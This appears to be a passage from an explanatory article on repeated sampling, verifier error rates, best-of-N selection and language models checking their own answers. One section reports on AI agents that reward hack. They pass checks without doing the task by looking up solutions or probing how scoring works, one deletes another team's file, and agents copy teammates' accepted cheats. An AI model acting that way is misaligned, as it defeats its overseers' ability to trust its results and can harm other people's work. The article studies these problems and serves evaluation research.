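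Small numbers of attempts helped too. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model, at 0.72 cents each, solved 29.6% of the issues, compared with 26.7% for one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 17 cents. These prices exclude the cost of running the tests. If every attempt is tested, the five DeepSeek attempts are still cheaper as long as a test run costs less than about 3 cents.

Some of the weakest models gained most. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems. But eight Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts each, even though that many attempts allow more than 13 bits of selection. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

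### Why coverage follows a power law

If every SWE-bench issue had the same 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would solve 58% of them and 250 would solve practically all. The real figures, 30% and 56%, are much lower because issues differ in difficulty, and most of the extra attempts go to issues the agent has already solved or will hardly ever solve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that putting an average success rate into the coverage formula always overstates coverage unless the rate is the same for every issue.

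Brown and colleagues found that a different curve often fits coverage across a whole benchmark:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data, so the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks as a power of k. This is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues solved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). After k samples, a loop has probably solved the problems where p is well above 1/k and failed on those where p is well below it. The failure rate across the benchmark is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. For instance, if all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k. The paper proves that, under mild conditions,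 coverage follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p does near zero.

They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests used in repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. Success on each problem or request followed the exponential curve. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't show a power law overall, because every request succeeded within the budget and no very hard ones remained. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also starts from a spread of failure rates, in a model that imperfectly recalls memorized items. The power law thus reflects the mix of problems in a benchmark and needn't hold for another mix.

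This makes large loops hard to forecast from small experiments, because the outcome depends on problems that the small experiment rarely or never solves. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, got better forecasts than a fitted power law by estimating the distribution of p directly and giving the hardest problems more samples. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem can't determine coverage for more than n samples without further assumptions, even if the benchmark has unlimited problems. For example, zero successes in ten runs is the expected result whether p is zero or one in a thousand, but in the second case a loop with 5,000 samples would succeed more than 99% of the time.

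### How much do current models gain?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult math problems with answers that are hard to guess and that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of these problems.

| Runs per problem | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
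| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that coverage would level off below 50%. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no solutions. Those failures don't show that p is zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and it takes 709 samples to have an even chance of success.

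One run of a stronger model can match many runs of a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the benchmark's hardest tier, and a single run of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share.

A few extra attempts still help newer models on some tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-building tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. It solved ten of those 18 every time. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found a smaller gain for Qwen3.8-Max, from 22.8% with one attempt to 27.9% with three. The model solved nothing in 20 of the 46 task families.

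Independent attempts may not always be the best use of a budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting the budget raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67% to 70% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs, though the test had only twelve problems. Within one long run, a model can use what it learned from a failed approach, which raises p for the next one, whereas p stays the same across independent samples.

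Even with a perfect check and a generous budget, p can be too small for selection to help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures still open in August 2026, with Lean as the checker and $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four systems resolved none. Earlier attempts by people and machines had failed on these problems, so the low scores are weak evidence about mathematics in general, but Lean would have accepted a correct proof of any of them.

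## What happens when the check makes mistakes?

Few verifiers are as reliable as Lean. A test suite can miss a bug, and an expert can overlook a wrong step in an argument. Verifiers also reject good work. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a standard grading script for grade-school word problems. The script looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so it rejects many correct solutions that phrase the answer differently.

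Two probabilities describe a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates. The *true-pass rate*, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate. The *false-pass rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose a sample is correct with probability p. The probability that it is correct and passes is t × p, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is f × (1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

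P(right | accepted) = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. If p, the probability that a sample is correct, is 0.05, then 100,000 samples contain 5,000 correct candidates, of which 4,500 pass, and 95,000 wrong ones, of which 1,900 pass. An accepted answer is right 70% of the time. If p is 0.001, 90 correct candidates pass, along with 1,998 wrong ones, and an accepted answer is right 4% of the time. The verifier has the same error rates in both cases, but the harder task produces far more wrong candidates for each correct one.

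The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f, which is 45 here. At p = 0.05 the odds go from 1:19 to 45:19, and at p = 0.001 they go from 1:999 to 45:999.

### Why more samples don't help

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make a passing answer more trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for a loop that draws N independent samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random. If s = t × p + f × (1 − p) is the probability that a sample passes, then

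P(loop returns a right answer) = (t × p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one sample passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the result of Bayes' rule and doesn't contain N, so it acts as a ceiling. For the example verifier, the formula gives these results:

| Samples | Coverage, p = 5% | Loop returns a right answer | Coverage, p = 0.1% | Loop returns a right answer |
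|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 70% | 63% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 70% | over 99% | 4.3% |

With a perfect verifier, the loop would succeed as often as the coverage columns indicate.

Selecting among N samples can multiply the chance of success by at most N. A flawed verifier adds a second limit of t/f, where t is the rate at which it accepts correct answers and f is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A $10 million effort has 100,000 times the budget of a $100 safety test, a difference of 16.6 bits. But if t/f is 45, the verifier limits the gain to 5.5 bits, so the extra budget helps little.

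For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time at p = 0.001, the false-pass rate has to fall from 2% to about one in 10,000. At p = one in a million, it has to be about one in 10 million. A loop that searches for very rare successes therefore needs a verifier that passes wrong candidates even more rarely. Rejecting correct candidates is less serious. If the false-pass rate is zero, a low true-pass rate only means the loop needs more samples.

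### What happens with real test suites

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each adds many more tests to an older benchmark. The researchers used the older tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

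Some of the wrong programs that passed had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among passing answers, no number of samples will let the weak model match a single call to the strong one. This was true of several models compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the example above, where p is 5%, any model that is right more than 70% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate than the loop. The earlier comparison of cost per correct answer assumed a perfect verifier, so it doesn't apply when the weaker model can't reach the required accuracy.

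Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed were wrong.

Stronger models have higher false-pass rates than weaker ones. Iyengar calculated how often each model's wrong HumanEval programs passed the original tests, and found rates of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which the tests are less likely to catch, but they make far fewer mistakes overall. For illustration, if the weak model were right 10% of the time, the strong one were right 90% of the time, and every correct program passed, then at these false-pass rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

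A fixed set of tests therefore becomes less useful as the generator improves. When every correct program passes, passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for Vicuna but only by about 3 for GPT-4o.

The models behind these HumanEval and MBPP results all date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar's analysis is from October 2026, but it reuses samples that other researchers released. Current models would produce different percentages, but the ceiling applies to any generator whose wrong answers sometimes pass the check.

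Coverage figures can also be too high, because they count wrong answers that pass the check. The 56% that Bradley Brown and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Lite, for example, includes any wrong fix that passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that using the same tests as verifier and benchmark hides such mistakes.

### When should a loop give up?

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, extra attempts do no harm beyond using more computation. But shipping a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than admitting failure. Stroebl and colleagues gave each loop one point for a correct program and zero for finding nothing, and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong program that passed the check. At a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the score ignored the computation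 used. The best number was often much higher at low penalties, especially for the Code Llama models, and fell to zero when the penalty was high enough.

Later attempts are riskier, even though the samples are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty and every rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

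By Bayes' rule, those numbers imply that a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, so a program that passes on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. The figure falls to 42% on the third attempt and eventually settles at 37%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts.

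*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for training data. Developers often train a model on its own attempts that passed a check, and a hard problem may take many attempts before one passes. The more attempts a problem needed, the more likely the accepted answer is wrong. The answers to the hardest problems, which would otherwise be the most valuable, are therefore the least reliable.

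### What changes when the loop picks the highest score?

Many loops rank candidates by a score instead of accepting or rejecting them. The score often comes from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict how people would rate an output. As best-of-N draws more samples, the true quality of the chosen answer can rise for a while and then fall, instead of leveling off.

Suppose 10% of a predictor's answers are correct, 89.9% are plainly wrong, and 0.1% are wrong but get the highest score. Correct answers get the next highest score. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the N samples include at least one correct answer and no misleading ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

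| Samples | Chance that the top-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 44 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

The average score of the chosen answer rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

A verifier with the same blind spot would do much less damage if it only accepted or rejected answers. It would accept both the correct answers and the misleading ones, and 99% of the accepted answers would be correct at any sample size. Ranking is worse here because it puts the rare misleading answers above the correct ones. Iyengar proves more generally that as N grows, accuracy under ranking approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, while accuracy under acceptance approaches the average accuracy of all the answers that pass.

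Ranking answers by score can also be better, if the highest scores are trustworthy. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines many imperfect verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language models judged each answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave only about 43%, slightly less than using a single judgment by one language model.

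Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and colleagues of how optimizing against a reward model can make true performance worse. By 2025, theorists were trying to relate this damage to the verifier's errors. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* describes work by Aminian and colleagues on best-of-N when the score's average squared error is limited, and work by Dorner and colleagues on how a verifier's error rates affect the tradeoff between accuracy and computation. The paper also adds the generator's coverage to the analysis. A small average error may not protect a large search. In the example above, the score misplaces only one answer in a thousand, so its average error could be tiny, but a search through 10,000 samples will almost certainly find one of those answers.

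### Would more or stricter checks help?

In theory, combining checks is very effective. Suppose a candidate has to pass three verifiers, each with the original true-pass rate of 90% and false-pass rate of 2%, and their mistakes are independent. The combined true-pass rate is 73%, and the combined false-pass rate is eight in a million. At p = 0.001, 99% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 4% for a single verifier.

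Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio t/f got slightly worse, so the extra judgments didn't help. On GPQA, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, nine judgments reduced false passes by a quarter and, with 64 samples, raised the loop's success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

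Stricter acceptance can also raise the ceiling if it eliminates wrong answers faster than right ones, but it needs extra attempts to make up for the correct candidates it rejects. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an agent resolved 32.5% of issues in one attempt. Filtering that single attempt through a language model lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's method used no filter with a single attempt, a lenient filter with two attempts and a stricter filter with four or more.

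The right score threshold for accepting an answer also depends on the generator. On MATH-500, Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from two Llama 3.1 models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Setting the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed this pattern, but an ordinary test suite has no threshold to adjust.

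Iyengar therefore recommends a small pilot run on tasks with known answers to estimate p, t and f before deciding how to use the budget. In his tests, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The method needs a trustworthy way to grade the pilot, and without one people can't tell where the ceiling is.

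### Optimizing the check instead of the goal

In the example with p = 0.001, a single sample passes about 2% of the time, so a loop with 1,000 samples almost always returns something that passes. But 96% of what it returns is wrong, so the loop's pass rate is a poor measure of its success.

Whether a loop optimizes for the intended goal depends on how accurate its check is. The slogan that loops work where checking is easier than producing leaves this out, because "easier" describes only the effort a check takes, and an easy check is enough to make a loop optimize for something. A poor check limits how much a loop can help with a difficult goal, including a harmful one, but the loop can still be good at producing whatever the check rewards. For example, a loop that scores business plans by how convincing they sound may become very good at finding convincing plans, whether or not the plans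 would work.

The wrong answers discussed so far passed the check by accident. An agent that can explore its environment may also find ways to pass without doing the task, which people call *reward hacking*. The false-pass rate then depends on what the agent tries as well as on the verifier.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

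These figures show how much models differ, but they are not false-pass rates, because some of the cheating breaks other rules without fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was using. When only passing results are selected, even a low rate of false passes can make up a large share of them. If an agent honestly solves a very hard task in 0.1% of attempts and fools the verifier in another 0.8%, only one in nine passing results is genuine.

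On harder tasks, cheating can account for a large share of apparent successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which an agent passes by finding a secret string of text. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% without cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Even if the verifier recognized the right string every time, it didn't check whether the agent had done the work. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked, according to noze's *The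 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not enough to make a weak check safe. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Rejecting a cheat may not be enough either, if agents making later attempts can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

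This is a problem for loops that keep notes on failed attempts, like the first example loop, because the agent can learn a cheat from them. The false-pass rate may then rise from one round to the next, which lowers the ceiling. A loop could keep the error messages in its notes and remove the rejected cheats, if the verifier detects them.

Loops that save accepted results and build on them have a related problem. *NOVA* (2026) models a system that searches for new knowledge and keeps whatever its verifier accepts. Valid new discoveries become rarer as the system uses up those within its reach. If the false-pass rate stays the same, errors can start to enter the collection faster than new discoveries do, so the verifier has to become more accurate as the search goes on. Near the limits of what the system can discover, that accuracy takes more and more effort per candidate, and checking candidates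 can become the bottleneck instead of producing them.

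## Can a model check its own answers?

Only some tasks come with a test suite or a proof checker. For the rest, the easiest verifier to set up is the predictor itself. A program samples several answers from the predictor, then prompts it to judge whether each one is correct. If this worked well, a loop could improve a predictor at almost any task without outside help.

Some early work gave reasons to doubt that models can check their own answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that, to the extent that a language model retrieves text instead of running an algorithm, complexity theory gives no reason to expect checking to be easier for it than generating. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* tested several open and commercial models and found that they weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

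### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into a measurement. Let f be the generator, g the verifier, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight. A simple filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, gives a reweighted generator. The *GV-Gap* is the resulting change in average quality:

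GV-Gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

In self-checking, f and g are the same model.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. The generator gives five answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $10, using 0.833 hours | Yes | Accept |
| $10, using 5/6 of an hour | Yes | Accept |
| $6, using half an hour | No | Reject |
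| $10, using $0.20 a minute | Yes | Reject |
| $8, using half an hour and adding a $2 bonus | No | Accept |

Three of the five answers (60%) are correct. The verifier accepts three answers, and two of those (66.7%) are correct. The GV-Gap is therefore 6.7 percentage points.

The GV-Gap of a filter on a single question is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. It is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Even a poor verifier can therefore produce a gap, as this one does by accepting two-thirds of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones.

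The *relative GV-Gap* divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. The example has 40 points of room, so the relative gap is about 17%. Song and colleagues introduced this measure because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

They list three conditions for a model to improve itself by checking its own work. Its answers have to vary, because a filter can't choose among identical answers. Its verdicts have to be informative about the quality of those answers. Finally, if developers train the model on the filtered answers, the new model has to match their quality. Such training is a form of *distillation*, in which the predictor learns to produce directly what the loop found by search. A loop around a fixed predictor has to meet only the first two conditions.

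Measuring the gap before training also keeps the effects of training out of the measurement. In one experiment, two models improved by more than their GV-Gap after a round of training because they had learned to put their answers in the format the benchmark expected.

### Results for models from 2023 and 2024

Song and colleagues tested *base models* from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. For each question, the researchers had the model generate 128 answers and judge each one once.

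On math problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of checking, even though they solved some problems. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in training, at least when the prompt asked for reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

An experiment that paired different generators and verifiers helps explain why. The table below shows the GV-Gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on grade-school word problems, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). The score was the probability that the verifier assigned to the label "Correct".

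| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

A stronger verifier widens the gap, while a stronger generator usually narrows it because its errors are fewer and harder to spot. When a larger model checks itself, these effects partly cancel. The gaps for self-checking are 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. A weak verifier can also reduce accuracy. Filtering the largest model's answers through the smallest model lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

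The gap also depended on the kind of task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, but the gap was below one point at every size. Song and colleagues think checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so having a model check its answer adds little.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, since a completed grid is easy to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles with 4×4 grids. The 72B Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. The check takes the same few steps for every model, but only the largest models performed those steps reliably enough to benefit. The researchers suspect that the training data contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking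 Sudoku.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When the researchers trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own accepted answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. For the 7B model, coverage with a few samples rose from round to round, but coverage with many samples fell. The model had become more consistent, and on some questions it may have settled on a wrong answer, possibly because it failed to recognize correct answers that it rarely gave.

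### How much do newer models gain?

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two recent models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model produced eight answers to each problem, then picked one using its own judgment. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

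Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the improvement a perfect verifier would have provided. That implies a single answer was right about 35% of the time, so self-selection gained about 7 points and a perfect verifier would have gained another 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement.

These results are compatible with a positive GV-Gap. Song and colleagues measure how much checking improves on a single answer, while Jain measures how far it falls short of a perfect check. A stronger generator can increase both numbers if it finds correct answers to more problems but recognizes only some of those answers.

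Jain found a larger shortfall for the stronger of the two generators. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a larger study points in the same direction. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers caught fewer of the errors that stronger generators made and were less likely to accept correct answers to hard problems. Self-selection may therefore be least reliable when a strong model attempts hard problems, where a loop would otherwise be most useful.

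Using a different model as the verifier can help. In Jain's experiment, a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The experiment used 86 problems, so these are differences of three problems and two, which are weak evidence by themselves.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 37 models and nine benchmarks. Its measure, verifier gain, is essentially the GV-Gap of a filter. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using verifiers from other model families. The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-checking.

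That seems to contradict the finding that the relative gap grows with training. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work as they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognize, asking it to check again adds little. If so, a single answer from a reasoning model already includes some of the gain that a loop would have added to an older model.

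The explanation is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show that the checks work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that most such checks have little effect on the final answer.

### Facts and stories

Models showed almost no generator-verifier gap for facts on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap at an intermediate stage, when a model can recognize a fact but often fails to recall it. The rarest facts show no gap because a model can't recognize them.

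The scores of 2013 basketball games are at the intermediate stage for GPT-5.4. The model is right half the time when asked for a score. It accepts the correct score 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version, it will confirm only the correct one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

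If those rates applied to the model's own guesses, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. A loop would probably gain much less, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores in the experiment, while a model's own wrong guesses are scores it already rates as plausible. The model may also never guess the right score for some games. Song and colleagues filtered the models' own answers, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, so the two studies measured different things. An average over thousands of questions could also hide a gap that exists only for moderately familiar facts.

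Models can even be worse at checking answers than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Their self-checks wouldn't reliably catch an outdated answer.

Creative writing has no correct answer to recognize. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair, and choose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single sampled story more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B one.

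GPT-5.2 might share preferences with Qwen3 that human readers don't have, so this result alone doesn't establish that the stories were better. The researchers also trained the 4B model to write stories that its original version preferred. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. A loop can therefore make progress on a goal that has no mechanical check.

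But the model had some human help, because the researchers wrote the list of criteria that the judge applied, such as having a clear plot. When training used the whole list from the start, the model's score kept rising while its win rate against the original leveled off within a few hundred steps. Introducing the criteria one at a time kept the stories improving for more than 1,000 steps. With just one criterion, the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, although the model kept getting better at that criterion.

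This may be why the improvement lasted, whereas self-training on word problems stalled after a few rounds. Song and colleagues expect improvement to stop when no new information enters the process, and here each new criterion gave the model another standard to meet.

### Can a model learn to check better?

Changing how a model checks its answers can help without any training. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Choosing by pairwise comparison improved final accuracy by up to 10% on programming and mathematics problems. A model rating one answer at a time has no fixed standard for what deserves an 8, and it tends to overrate plausible mistakes. Song and colleagues found that 10 was the most common score from every model they examined.

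Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. Singh and colleagues used a method borrowed from chess tournaments, which pairs answers with similar records. This concentrates the comparisons on closely matched answers and reduces the number needed to between 16 and 48.

Combining different checks from the same model can also help. Song and colleagues found that verdicts from different prompts were only weakly correlated. Keeping only the answers that passed every check usually widened the gap.

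Developers can also train the skill directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, rewarding one version of each for solving the problems and another version only for correctly judging its own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
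|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model correspondingly better at checking answers. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but for the 7B model, training to solve improved checking almost as much as training to check did.

Learning to check also made the models better at solving. Across six benchmarks, the 1.5B model averaged 21.7% after training to check and 20.2% after training to solve. The 7B model was about equally accurate after either kind of training, but it used a quarter as many tokens after training to check.

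This experiment used an answer key to determine whether each verdict was right and set the rewards accordingly. After training, the models could check answers without outside help, but they needed a reliable outside check to learn how. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks without an answer key.

### Why a model misses its own errors

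When a model checks itself, the knowledge and habits that produced a mistake can also lead the model to approve it. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of arithmetic questions correctly. The first makes random slips, so it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. It checks an answer by working the problem again and accepts it if the results match. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, while a wrong one passes only if the model repeats its slip, which happens 2% of the time. As a result, 99.4% of accepted answers are right.

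The second model has a misconception. It always answers the same four-fifths of the questions correctly and always makes the same mistake on the rest. When it checks an answer by working the problem again, it gets the same result, so every answer passes and accuracy stays at 80%. More samples or checks won't help, because the model never gives the right answer to the questions it gets wrong and always approves its wrong one.

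Real models are somewhere in between. Lu and colleagues found that the more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training Qwen models to reason made them much better at solving problems but raised the rate at which they accepted their own wrong answers. The same training made them more useful as verifiers for other model families.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared self-checking on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, where a wrong answer may come from a slip in reasoning, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. Phalod measured how often a model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

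For a 7B Qwen model on the science questions, this figure was 56% with a standard measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and 89% when the model was asked to check itself. On the misconception questions, self-checking raised it only from 59% to 67%. For a small model called TinyLlama, self-checking lowered the figure on the misconception questions from 56% to 36%, which is worse than guessing.

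This pattern fits the idea that self-checks catch slips better than misconceptions, although Phalod warns that the two sets of questions don't cleanly separate the two kinds of error. The experiment also compared answers to different questions, whereas a loop has to choose among answers to the same question.

### Noise and bias in self-training

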